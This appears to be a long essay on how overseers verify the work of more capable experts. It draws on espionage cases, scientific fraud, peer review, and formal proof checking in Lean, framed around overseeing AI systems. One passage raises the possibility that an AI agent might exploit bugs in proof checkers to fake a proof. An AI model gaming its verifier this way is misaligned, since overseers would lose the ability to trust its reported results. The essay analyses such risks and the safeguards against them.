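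Dividing knowledge makes such checking harder, because people can't correct work they aren't allowed to see. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, persuaded Groves to let its scientists discuss their work fairly freely with each other. This helped them solve problems, but it also meant that more people understood the bomb.

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist and communist, arrived in the United States with a British team in December 1943. American officials accepted British assurances that he was trustworthy. At Los Alamos he worked on the theory of implosion, the method of setting off the plutonium bomb, so he needed to know how the bomb worked. In June 1945, weeks before the first test, he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of it. Dividing knowledge can limit what an outsider learns, but it can't stop someone from leaking a secret he needs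 for his job.

Fuchs's colleagues, among the cleverest people alive, didn't suspect him. In 1949, American codebreakers found evidence against him in old Soviet telegrams, and he confessed in January 1950. The codebreakers needed the telegrams and skill with ciphers to catch him, but they didn't need to understand how an implosion bomb worked.

The same security system removed Oppenheimer. After the war he advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, and in 1949 he opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In November 1953 William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The commission suspended his security clearance and held a hearing in the spring of 1954.

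There were real grounds for the case against Oppenheimer. He had associated with many communists, and he admitted that he had lied to security officers in 1943 about an approach made on behalf of the Soviet Union. But the charges also covered his advice on the hydrogen bomb, and the Atomic Energy Commission's lawyer could use secret files that the defence could not see. All three members of the hearing board found Oppenheimer loyal, yet they voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commissioners then voted four to one against him, citing defects in his character. The chemist Ward Evans dissented on the board and the physicist Henry Smyth on the commission, each the only scientist on his panel.

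Edward Teller, a rival expert and the hydrogen bomb's leading advocate, contributed to the decision against Oppenheimer. He testified that he would prefer to see the country's vital interests in hands he understood better and therefore trusted more. Overseers may naturally want the same, but this preference counts against anyone whose thinking is hard to follow. Historians who have since studied Soviet intelligence records have found no good evidence that Oppenheimer was a spy. In 2022 the US energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, voided the decision because the commission had broken its own rules.

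Security officials thus missed the spy and removed an adviser who was probably not one. In both cases they had all the power they needed but no reliable way to tell whom to use it on.

### When control fails completely

Venice and the atomic project are attractive examples partly because their governments stayed in charge, but other governments lost control to people they had appointed.

In January 49 BC the Roman Senate ordered Julius Caesar to give up his army. He had commanded it in Gaul for nearly a decade, and the soldiers were more loyal to him than to the Senate. Caesar marched on Italy instead. The Senate had Pompey, one of Rome's most successful generals, to oppose him, but Caesar won. By early 44 BC Caesar was dictator for life, and his opponents saw no way to remove him except by killing him.

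In November 1799 a group of French politicians led by Emmanuel Sieyès recruited Napoleon Bonaparte to provide the force for a coup, expecting to run the new government themselves. Within weeks Napoleon had reshaped Sieyès's draft constitution to give himself most of the power. He became consul for life in 1802 and emperor in 1804. Voters approved each step in a referendum, but his government had falsified the first count, so the referendums were of little use as Hurwicz's last link.

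| | Powers the overseers kept | Did rival experts serve them? | Could the person rewrite the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doges of Venice | elections, councils, arrest and trial | yes, other experienced nobles | no |
| Robert Moses | federal vetoes; a merger, if the bondholders agreed | few | yes, for decades |
| Atomic scientists | money, materials and clearances | yes | no, though Oppenheimer won an exception |
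| Caesar | votes, without enough force behind them | yes, but they lost | yes, after winning a civil war |
| Napoleon | very few after the coup | few who would oppose him | yes, within weeks |

Five cases are too few to establish a rule, but the last column fits the outcomes better than the one before it. Pompey's skill didn't save the Senate, whereas no doge managed to rewrite his own promise. Control of armed men also matters. The Council of Ten could arrest Faliero because its guards obeyed it, while Caesar's soldiers obeyed him rather than the Senate.

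### Borrowing expertise from the overseen

Some overseers keep all their legal powers but depend on the people they watch for the knowledge to use them. The US Federal Aviation Administration lets Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying Boeing's aircraft. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about a flight-control system on the 737 MAX. The system had played a part in two crashes that killed 346 people. The agency had the legal power to ground the aircraft before either crash, but the people who knew most about the danger worked for Boeing.

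The European Union's AI Office, which enforces rules for the most capable AI models, may face a similar problem. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece from July 2026, argues that the Office must draw much of its expertise from the organisations it regulates. It gives no figures, but the claim is plausible because few people outside the companies that build such models have worked on them. Former employees can be valuable to a regulator because they know where to look, as Bankman-Fried's former colleagues did when they helped prosecutors. But some may hope to return to the industry, and even the honest ones may share its blind spots and so tend to make the same mistakes as the companies.

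The article also argues that overseers lose skill when an AI system does the work they used to practise on. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI may stop noticing strategic omissions. In flight-simulator studies the article describes, error rates reached about 55% when an automated system was wrong, even though the information needed to catch the mistake was available. Hiring more experts would not solve this unless they kept practising.

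The EU's AI Act gives the Office some of the advantages Venice had. The Office can demand documents and test models, and the European Commission, of which it is part, can fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies contributed to the code of practice that spells out how to comply with the Act, but unlike Moses they could not write the law into their own contracts. The Act also provides for a panel of independent scientists who can formally alert the Office to a dangerous model. The panel will help only if the EU can find enough scientists who understand the newest models and don't depend on the companies for their jobs, funding or access. It is harder to say whether such powers would restrain an AI system itself, rather than the company that makes it.

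## How do scientists catch errors and fraud by gifted colleagues?

A legislature can overrule an expert it doesn't understand, but it has to ask other scientists whether the expert's scientific results are right. Michael Polanyi's *The Republic of Science* (1962) tries to explain how scientists can judge each other's work when none of them understands more than a tiny part of science. Polanyi was a distinguished chemist before he turned to philosophy, and his own early work is an awkward case for his account.

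### Neighbours who can judge each other

Polanyi pointed out that scientists can usually judge an area somewhat wider than their own specialty. An astronomer knows enough physics to judge some work on hot gases, a physicist who studies gases can judge some chemistry, and a chemist can judge some research on drugs. The astronomer can't assess a drug study, but she has reason to trust it because each person in the chain holds the next to standards they both understand. Polanyi wrote that scientific opinion is "not held by any single human mind". Scientists referee each other's papers and grant applications, and their combined judgments determine what journals publish and what agencies fund, without anyone being in charge of the whole system.

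A chain is useful only if the people in it have looked at their neighbours' work and would object to a mistake. If each link is sound 95% of the time, a chain of ten links is sound only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Science has many overlapping chains, which helps. If two independent chains of ten connect the astronomer to the drug study, at least one is sound about 84% of the time. But chains aren't independent if they all end at one laboratory that nobody else has visited.

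When a scientist's work overlaps with nobody else's, as with a mathematician whose proof no one else can follow, no colleague can vouch for it. Colleagues then tend to judge it by the person's reputation, or by whether the conclusion sounds plausible. Polanyi thought plausibility should count for a lot, even when colleagues can follow the work. In 1947 Lord Rayleigh, an eminent physicist, published simple experiments apparently showing that hydrogen atoms could pass a surprisingly large amount of energy to a metal wire. The physicists Polanyi asked could find nothing wrong with the experiments, but they didn't believe the result or bother to repeat it. Polanyi concluded that they had missed nothing by ignoring it.

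Polanyi describes scientists judging colleagues in neighbouring fields, who differ from them mainly in what they have studied. His account explains how a chemist can judge a biologist, but it gives less reason to think that ordinary chemists can judge a chemist who is far better than all of them. They would need either a few colleagues nearly as good as that chemist or a way to test the results without following the reasoning.

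### Taking results on trust

Scientists often don't check a colleague's work even when they have the skill to. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that they mostly don't have the time. His example was a particle physics paper with 99 authors. People spent about 50 person-years building and improving the equipment and perhaps another 50 collecting data. Five groups then divided up the analysis, measuring 300,000 interesting events to find the 47 they wanted. Many of the authors wouldn't have known how their colleagues got a given number in the paper. A physicist redoing the whole experiment alone would have finished long after better methods had made the result obsolete.

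Hardwig concluded that even experts act as laypeople for much of their working lives. They believe a result because they have good reason to think that someone else has good reason to believe it. They repeat an experiment only if it is important and something about it seems "fishy". So although Polanyi's overlapping competence means that some scientists could catch a colleague's error, they may not have tried.

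Hardwig also thought that dishonesty mattered less between experts than between an expert and a layperson, because experts can test each other's arguments and will catch anyone who cheats. He may be right in the long run, but dishonesty can do a lot of harm before anyone catches it.

### What peer reviewers notice

Before publishing a paper, most journals send it to a few specialists, called peer reviewers, to check. In 2008 Sara Schroter and colleagues tested how many errors reviewers notice by adding nine major and five minor ones to each of three reports of medical trials. Between 418 and 522 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a leading medical journal, reviewed each paper. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, they found on average 2.58 of the major errors in one paper and no more than about 3 in any of them. *Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing* reports that no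 reviewer in experiments of this kind has ever found every error, and some have found none.

Editors usually ask more than one referee. If each referee independently had a one-in-three chance of finding any given error, three referees would together find about 70% of the errors, or six of the nine. The true figure is probably lower, because some errors are harder to see than others and referees tend to miss the same ones.

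Training doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* reports that training and mentoring schemes have had little effect. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* describes a later study in which reviewers found only a fifth of the deficiencies in how a set of randomised trials reported their methods and results. These reviewers were volunteers with limited time, and the people they were checking weren't much abler than they were. Referees also seldom receive the data or code behind a paper, as *(Errors in statistical tests)3* points out.

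Schroter's team planted errors that an attentive reader could find in the text, but a fraudster can write a paper with no such errors.

### Two years of false breakthroughs

In February 2000 Jan Hendrik Schön, a young physicist at Bell Labs in New Jersey, published a paper in *Science* about making electronic devices from organic crystals. He and his colleagues went on to report organic lasers, transistors made of single molecules, and a plastic superconductor, which carried electric current without resistance. By 2001 he was publishing a paper every eight days, according to *September 2002* (Garisto 2022). Physicists talked about a Nobel prize for him.

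He had made much of it up, and several groups of people who might have noticed did not.

An inquiry later found that Schön had carried out nearly all the measurements alone and that no colleague had witnessed any of the most significant results (Beasley, Datta and colleagues, 2002, *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct*). He applied a crucial insulating layer to the devices with a machine at his old university in Konstanz, Germany. His senior co-author, Bertram Batlogg, was a leading expert on superconductivity whose name made other people trust the papers. Batlogg asked for more data and details but never went to Konstanz to look.

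Some referees had doubts. Salon's *Big trouble in the world of "Big Physics"* (2002) reports that Teun Klapwijk, a Dutch specialist in superconductivity, objected to one of the papers, but the journal published it anyway. Managers at Bell Labs heard about problems in the autumn of 2001 and attributed them to sloppiness.

Meanwhile, about 100 research groups tried and failed to reproduce or build on Schön's results, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars. Physics World reported that people took these failures as evidence of how good Schön's team was. One physicist said Schön had "magic hands".

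This was less foolish than it sounds. Suppose an effect is real but so delicate that each laboratory has only a 10% chance of reproducing it within a year. Twenty laboratories would all fail 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), so their failure could easily be bad luck. With 100 laboratories, the chance falls to about 0.003%. But these figures hold only if the laboratories fail for separate reasons. If only one machine in the world can make the insulating layer well enough, all 100 will fail even though the effect is real. People could therefore blame the failures on not having the machine in Konstanz.

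### The noise that matched

In April 2002 some researchers at Bell Labs told Lydia Sohn, a physicist at Princeton, that two of Schön's graphs looked alike, though they described different devices. Any real measurement includes noise, small random wiggles that should never come out the same twice. Physics Today's *Bell Labs Convenes Committee to Investigate Questions of Scientific Misconduct* (2002) reports that when one curve was laid over the other, the noise at both ends matched wiggle for wiggle. Paul McEuen of Cornell then found the same noise in a third paper, on another material, and he and Sohn found more matching pairs. In May they alerted the journals and Bell Labs, 27 months after the first *Science* paper.

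Bell Labs appointed five scientists, led by Malcolm Beasley of Stanford, to investigate. Schön had deleted almost all his original data and no longer had a working device, so the committee extracted the numbers behind the graphs from electronic drafts of his papers. In the paper on superconducting plastic, one curve was another curve multiplied by 3.96, apart from a single point. Other results were so precise that he would have needed about 5,000 measurements to get them (*Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct*, Physics Today, 2002). Some curves came from a formula, and Schön told the committee that he thought a smoother line would look better.

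In September 2002 Beasley and colleagues reported that Schön had committed misconduct in 16 of the 24 allegations they examined. They cleared all his co-authors of misconduct but couldn't decide whether one of them should have checked more. Schön admitted mistakes but maintained that he had observed the effects. Bell Labs fired him.

The check that exposed Schön required almost no physics, since anyone could see that the noise in two graphs was identical. But it worked only because he was careless. A few lines of code would have given every graph its own noise, and McEuen would have had no duplicates to find. Comparing graphs is therefore a poor way to catch a cleverer cheat.

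Replication doesn't have this weakness, because skill with graphs can't make a false recipe work in another laboratory. In Schön's case, failed attempts were slow to accumulate and ambiguous, but they did make people suspicious. Salon quotes Sohn as saying that frustration at the failures "was hitting a crescendo" by then. Even so, only a couple of the sceptics and would-be replicators in dozens of laboratories became whistle-blowers, according to the journalist Eugenie Reich's book on the case, which Science 2.0's *Jan Hendrik Schön world class physics fraud gets last laugh* quotes.

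### Ranga Dias and the room-temperature superconductor

In 2020 Ranga Dias, a physicist at the University of Rochester, announced a superconductor that worked at room temperature, though only under enormous pressure. Physicist Jorge Hirsch told Undark that he saw many things wrong with the paper on the first day, including suspiciously smooth data (*A potential triumph in physics dogged by accusation and doubt*, 2023). Hirsch had long disputed the standard theory of superconductivity, which gave colleagues a reason to discount his complaints.

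Other critics questioned how Dias's team had subtracted background signals from its measurements. *Nature* retracted the paper in September 2022 over the objections of all nine authors. Michael Banks (2023), in *Superconductivity 'damaged' as researchers look to move on from retractions*, notes that three inquiries at Rochester found no evidence of misconduct. Six months after the retraction, *Nature* published a second paper from Dias and his colleagues, who claimed room-temperature superconductivity at far lower pressure.

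Many laboratories tried to make the new material and could not reproduce the result. One group reported a partial confirmation, but it had tested samples from Dias's team. It could therefore check the team's measurements, but not whether the published recipe worked.

This time, eight of the paper's 11 authors asked *Nature* to withdraw it, writing that it did not accurately reflect how they had obtained the materials or processed the data. *Nature* retracted it in November 2023. According to Inside Higher Ed, Dias's graduate students had raised concerns repeatedly. Scientific American's *Controversial Physicist Faces Mounting Accusations of Scientific Misconduct* describes a separate inquiry into an earlier paper, in which all four investigators found that the paper's figures didn't match the data Dias's collaborator Ashkan Salamat had supplied. The Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP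 reports that a later investigation, demanded by the US National Science Foundation, found evidence that Dias had fabricated data. Dias has denied any misconduct.

Rochester's first three inquiries cleared him, even though they had access to people and files that no outside critic had. A university has an interest in not finding fraud by one of its stars. *Nature*'s reviewers had let the second paper through after the first had been discredited. Karl Ziemelis, an editor who had defended the journal's reviewing during the Schön affair, said in Scientific American's *Nature Retracts Controversial Room-Temperature Superconductor Study* that peer review can't detect whether a paper accurately describes the research behind it.

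| Work | Published | Retraction or finding of misconduct | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schön's organic devices | from February 2000 | September 2002 | 31 months |
| Dias's first superconductor | October 2020 | September 2022 | 23 months |
| Dias's second superconductor | March 2023 | November 2023 | 8 months |
| A space-physics paper from the University of Sydney | 2014 | 2026 | about 12 years |

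The last row comes from Retraction Watch's *Another Sydney investigation of astrophysicist leads to retraction* (2026). An investigation had concluded that several of the retracted paper's figures were "likely fabricated". The difference in speed may reflect how many people cared about each result. A room-temperature superconductor would be worth a fortune, so dozens of laboratories tried to make one at once, while few people have a reason to repeat an ordinary result.

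Scientists don't always check an eminent colleague's work quickly, either. In 2026 alone, journals retracted 15 papers by Eliezer Masliah, formerly a top neuroscientist at the US National Institutes of Health, bringing his total to 32 (Retraction Watch's *Former NIH neuroscientist passes 30 retractions* (2026)). These retractions cover only the problems that somebody caught.

### When scientists reject a correct idea

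Scientists could avoid being fooled by people like Schön if they rejected every surprising claim, but they would then reject true discoveries too. Suppose scientists make 1,000 surprising claims, of which 100 are true. If their colleagues accept 90% of the true claims and 5% of the false ones, they end up with 90 discoveries and 45 mistakes. If they become stricter and accept 60% of the true claims and 1% of the false ones, they get 60 discoveries and 9 mistakes, so they avoid 36 mistakes but lose 30 discoveries.

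Polanyi's own theory of adsorption, the way gases stick to the surface of solids such as charcoal, was one of the true ideas that scientists rejected. In 1914 he proposed that the surface attracts gas molecules from some distance away, so that they can pile up in many layers. Chemists soon came to think this was impossible, because they believed the forces were electrical and the first layer of molecules would block them. After the First World War, Polanyi defended the theory at a meeting in Berlin attended by Albert Einstein and the chemist Fritz Haber, but neither accepted it.

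In 1930 the physicist Fritz London used the new quantum mechanics to show that the forces Polanyi's theory required exist and that other molecules don't block them. Most chemists still ignored the theory for many years. Polanyi recalled in a 1963 essay that he had not even taught it to his own students, because outside examiners would be marking them. Engineers now use versions of the theory to describe how activated charcoal takes up gases.

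Einstein and Haber were among the most able scientists alive, and their competence overlapped with Polanyi's, but the physics they needed to judge his work did not yet exist. Polanyi still defended the system that had rejected him. In *The Republic of Science* he accepted that scientific opinion sometimes suppresses excellent work for a time, but wrote that "these risks have to be taken" to keep out cranks. That was generous, since he had lost decades of recognition. But he had a successful career in other areas of chemistry, and a scientist with only one good idea might have been forgotten.

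Experimental discoveries can recover from rejection faster. In 1982 Dan Shechtman, an Israeli materials scientist, fired electrons through a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminium and manganese. They made a pattern of spots that, according to the textbooks, no crystal could produce. Colleagues told him he must be wrong, and he didn't manage to publish the result until late 1984. Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel prizes, attacked it until he died in 1994. But many laboratories could make the alloy and had a suitable microscope, and other researchers soon saw the same pattern. Shechtman won the Nobel prize for chemistry in 2011.

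### What does a replicator need?

The people who confirmed Shechtman's discovery needed the recipe, the equipment and enough training to use it, but they didn't have to be better scientists than Pauling. As with factoring, finding the answer is often much harder than checking it. Testing 500 alloys at one a week takes almost ten years, but a replicator who already knows which alloy to test needs only a week.

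Replicators can be fairly new to the subject. Doug Natelson, a physicist at Rice University who tried to reproduce Schön's superconducting plastic, described himself to Garisto as a neophyte at that kind of work. This made his failure harder for him to interpret, since he might have been doing something wrong. A success would have been much easier to interpret, because a beginner who follows a recipe and gets a superconductor has shown that the recipe works, even if they don't understand why.

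They also need a reason to do the work, because journals and universities reward new discoveries more than repetitions of old ones. Other scientists then have to pay attention to the result. Paul von Hippel, of the University of Texas at Austin, writes that social scientists often keep citing a finding after others have failed to replicate it, whereas chemists and physicists are better at correcting their errors. One likely reason is that chemists and physicists build directly on each other's results, so a false result soon disrupts someone else's experiment.

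The main weakness of replication is that the scientist being checked usually writes the description of the method. If it omits a step, by accident or on purpose, nobody can tell whether a replication failed because the claim is false or because the method was badly described. Hardwig's particle physicists have a different problem, since almost nobody can afford to build a second copy of their equipment.

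When a recipe is bad, colleagues can require its author to prove the result by repeating it in front of them, starting from raw materials rather than a finished sample. When Schön came under suspicion in 2002, he tried to repeat his own experiments and couldn't, and the Konstanz machine no longer produced the exceptional layers his results required. Anyone with ordinary training in physics could have discovered this two years earlier by travelling to Konstanz and asking him to make one more device.

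## How is a proof checked when only its author understands it?

A mathematician who doubts a colleague's proof has to read it, whereas a physicist who doubts a colleague's superconductor can try to make one. The proof may run to hundreds of pages and use a theory that only its author knows well. Reading is enough in principle, because a complete proof contains everything a checker needs, but people often don't read closely enough to notice a mistake.

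### Mistakes by trusted authors

Vladimir Voevodsky won a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, in 2002. In *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations* (2014), he described two of his own mistakes that went uncorrected for years.

From 1993, several groups of mathematicians studied one of Voevodsky's papers in seminars and used it in their work. None of them noticed a mistake in the proof of a key lemma, an intermediate result used to prove the main ones. Voevodsky found it only in 1999–2000, when he gave lectures on the subject at which Pierre Deligne, another Fields medallist, took notes and checked every step. He couldn't repair the lemma, but a weaker one turned out to be enough, and he published the corrected argument in 2006.

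The other mistake was in a theorem by Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov. In 1998 Carlos Simpson argued that the theorem was false, but he couldn't say where its proof went wrong, so readers couldn't tell whose paper contained the error. Other researchers avoided the theorem, but nobody pressed Voevodsky and Kapranov about it, and both had strong reputations. Voevodsky kept believing the theorem until 2013.

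Voevodsky concluded that a technical argument by a trusted author "is hardly ever checked in detail" if it is hard to check and looks like arguments known to be correct. Each reader has sensible reasons not to check it, because checking might take months, the author is probably right, and somebody else has presumably looked already. But if everyone reasons this way, a hundred readers may do less checking than Deligne did alone.

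### Perelman and Mochizuki

Some results are too important to take on trust. In 2002 and 2003 the Russian mathematician Grigori Perelman posted a proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem from 1904. The conjecture is that a closed three-dimensional shape is essentially a three-dimensional sphere if every loop in it can shrink to a point. FrenzyMath's *Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) describes the proof as three highly compressed papers totaling fewer than 70 pages. John Morgan and Gang Tian needed a book of more than 500 pages to fill in the details.

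Two other pairs, Bruce Kleiner with John Lott and Huai-Dong Cao with Xi-Ping Zhu, wrote their own versions of the proof. Kleiner and Lott found some incorrect statements and incomplete arguments, but they could repair them all with Perelman's methods. By 2006 most experts accepted the proof. They could follow it because Perelman had built on Ricci flow, a technique that many geometers already knew, and had explained his ideas in lectures. Writing out the missing steps also tests a proof better than reading it does, because the writer has to fill gaps that a reader might overlook.

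Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture went very differently. For whole numbers *a* + *b* = *c* with no common factor, the conjecture compares *c* with the product of the different primes that divide *a*, *b* or *c*. For 3 + 125 = 128, those primes are 2, 3 and 5, and their product is 30, much less than 128. Such cases are rare if the conjecture is true. More exactly, for any fixed power above 1, *c* is larger than the product raised to that power in only finitely many cases.

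In August 2012 Mochizuki, of Kyoto University, posted four papers, about 500 pages in total, based on his own inter-universal Teichmüller theory (IUT). O'Neil (2012), in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, argued that Mochizuki had to convince other mathematicians, who had no duty to try to understand him. This puts the burden of proof on the side that knows more, as in Shin's model of arbitration, but someone still has to decide whether that side has met it.

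Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, and Jakob Stix spent a week with Mochizuki in 2018. They concluded that one step, Corollary 3.12 in the third paper, had a serious gap. Mochizuki replied that they had oversimplified his theory and so misunderstood it. A Kyoto journal published the papers in 2021. Mochizuki was an editor of the journal but took no part in the decision. Mathematicians still disagree about the papers, and outsiders can't easily settle the matter, because a reader who can't follow a step can't tell whether something is missing or they have failed to understand it.

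### Twelve referees who were 99% certain

In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no way of packing equal balls fills a larger share of space than a grocer's pyramid of oranges, which fills about 74%. The proof, which Hales completed with Samuel Ferguson, combined hundreds of pages of argument with large computer calculations.

The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees to Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture. After about four years, they reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but couldn't certify all the computer calculations. More referees would probably have added little, because the remaining doubt was about calculations that no person could do by hand.

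Hales then set out to produce a formal proof, in which a computer checks every step, down to the basic rules of logic. He and a large team finished in 2014. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) puts the effort at about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines.

### How a proof assistant works

The software for writing and checking formal proofs is called a proof assistant. The most popular one among mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. It works like this:

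1. Someone writes the statement of the theorem in Lean's language, in which every term has an exact definition.
2. A person or an AI system writes a proof, often as short commands such as "simplify this" or "try each case". The proof can use anything in Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems.
3. Lean expands the commands into a full record of the proof, in which a rule or an earlier theorem justifies every step.
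4. A small program called the kernel goes through the record and tests whether each step really follows. If one doesn't, the kernel rejects the proof.

Suppose the theorem is that the sum of two even numbers is even. Call the numbers 2*k* and 2*m*. The prover has to supply a whole number *n* for which 2*k* + 2*m* = 2*n*. If the prover offers *n* = *k* + *m* and cites the rule *xy* + *xz* = *x*(*y* + *z*), the kernel substitutes 2, *k* and *m* for *x*, *y* and *z*, checks that the result is the required equation, and accepts the proof. If the prover offers *n* = *km* instead, no valid rule gives 2*k* + 2*m* = 2*km*, and the kernel rejects the proof.

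This matching takes no insight, and the kernel does it the same way whether the prover is a student or far more capable than any human. As with the sudoku grid, the prover's ability doesn't matter. The drawback is that the proof is long, because the prover has to write everything out. In an interactive proof, the checker can question the prover instead.

Lean also makes it easier to divide the work. De Moura says in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) that mathematicians love being able to work with people they have never met. Once Lean's kernel has accepted a stranger's lemma, they can build on it without knowing how competent the stranger is.

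Some mathematicians have wanted this kind of check on their own proofs. In December 2020 Scholze publicly asked for help formalising one of his proofs that he wasn't entirely sure of, as Quanta Magazine (2021) reported. About six months later, volunteers led by Johan Commelin confirmed the part that worried him. Scholze said the work had also helped him see why the proof worked.

### From work-years to days

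Formalising a major proof used to take years, but AI systems made it much faster in 2026. According to Hales, Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days and was 13 million lines long. At least two teams formalised the Poincaré conjecture in September. *A Lean Formalization of the Hamilton–Perelman Proof of the Three-Dimensional Poincaré Conjecture* (Chow, 2026) followed Perelman's route through Ricci flow. FrenzyMath mostly followed Morgan and Tian's book and did most of the work within half a month.

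*An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (Dong, 2026) explains how people and AI agents shared the job. Mathematicians outlined the proof and listed milestones, which were exact statements to prove along the way. Agents could then work on several milestones at once, and when they got stuck, the mathematicians could see where and help.

Nobody has yet formalised Mochizuki's proof. *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026) sets out a five-stage plan. He says his group is in the early, "skeletal" part of the first stage, which covers the disputed step. He considers the logic of that step simple, and values Lean more for communicating it in a form that people can't misread than for verifying it.

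A separate project, LANA, based at ZEN University in Japan, is also trying to verify the theory in Lean. Many of its members still found the disputed step unclear at the time of its July 2026 interim report, according to ZEN Mathematics Center's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026). They couldn't see, for instance, why two calculations should be equivalent. The project is withholding judgment on whether the proof has a gap or its members don't yet understand the theory well enough.

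Skeletal code can't settle this, because its author can enter the hard parts as assumptions and Lean will accept what follows from them. It could still help by making the dispute more specific, since both sides could point to the same line of code and ask whether anyone can prove it.

### What people still have to check

The kernel tests whether a proof establishes the formal statement. It can't test whether the formal statement says what people meant.

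Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives an example in his Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. Buzzard writes this in two lines of Lean that look right, but the formal statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

A statement that is true but says too little is more dangerous than a false one, because nobody can prove a false one. In 2026 the company Axiom produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of a certain kind of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that the proof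 worked. If a definition wrongly left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and the proof would have failed. But if a definition were so loose that the list automatically included every simple group, the proof would still have worked and the theorem would be worthless.

A formal proof may also cover less than the paper it comes with. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, with Lean code for 290 of their theorems. Xena reports that in about 38 cases the code didn't state the main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader could easily assume so.

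Even when a Lean proof establishes the same theorem as a written proof, it may use a different argument. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a study of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. In that study, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. The kernel's approval of the Lean proof is therefore no evidence about whether the written argument is sound.

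The proof checker itself also needs to be checked. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding software bugs in 2026, and that people found several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some wondered whether an AI agent with a hard theorem to prove might exploit a bug instead of finding a real proof. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless asked to. Still, such bugs would make the capability gap matter again, since a more capable prover would be better at finding them.

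The usual precaution is to run several checkers written by different programmers. Breitner counts 36 such checkers. If three checkers each had a 1% chance of wrongly accepting a proof, and their errors were independent, all three would accept it one time in a million. But if Lean's logic itself contains a contradiction, the errors are correlated, because every checker follows that logic. Breitner therefore built a checker called con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a false statement, provided that standard set theory is consistent. Mathematicians have relied on set theory for about a century, so its consistency is much safer to trust than a new program.

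### The Riemann hypothesis

A claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis soon put these safeguards to a hard test. The hypothesis, from 1859, is that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. The zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are spaced. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and are almost always wrong.

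On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis he had found with the company's AI model Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper to explain it. At ten seconds a line, a person would need more than 23 years of full-time work to read it once. The next day, volunteers certified it as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how the volunteers answered four questions that Buzzard had proposed eight days before the release.

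| Question | How they answered it |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement right? | It was already in Mathlib, and experts had vetted it |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement and not a look-alike? | Two independent programs compared the two statements |
| Is every step valid? | Lean's kernel, con-leche and several other checkers accepted the exported proof |

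*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described the formal statement more than a year earlier, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could choose what would count as success. The volunteers also ran the final checks on an exported copy that couldn't execute any code, in case the original contained something malicious.

The same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written by Alessandro Masullo without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. According to Torres, about eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several readers had used AI models to find problems in it. Although people could read Masullo's proof, months of expert reading had not settled whether it was correct. People were confident in the other proof within a day, even though nobody had read it.

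### What a certificate leaves open

Alpöge said a written version of his proof would take about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Mathematicians can already use the theorem, but they can't yet say which ideas make it true or what else those ideas might prove. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling those ideas to take years, Torres reports.

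People understand at least part of another AI result, on matrix multiplication. The school method for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* tables of numbers takes about *n*³ operations. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4. For *n* = 10,000, this exponent gives about a billion operations instead of a trillion, ignoring constant factors, which can be very large.

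The result has two halves. The first is a method that achieves 9/4, which OpenAI published in October and outside researchers have since proved again, according to Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026). Their work is evidence that somebody outside the company can follow the argument. The second half is that no method can do better, and proving this means ruling out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. OpenAI formalised the exponent in Lean. The formalisation matters all the more because many researchers had expected the answer to be 2, and anyone who ignored implausible results, as Polanyi's colleagues did, would have rejected a correct proof.

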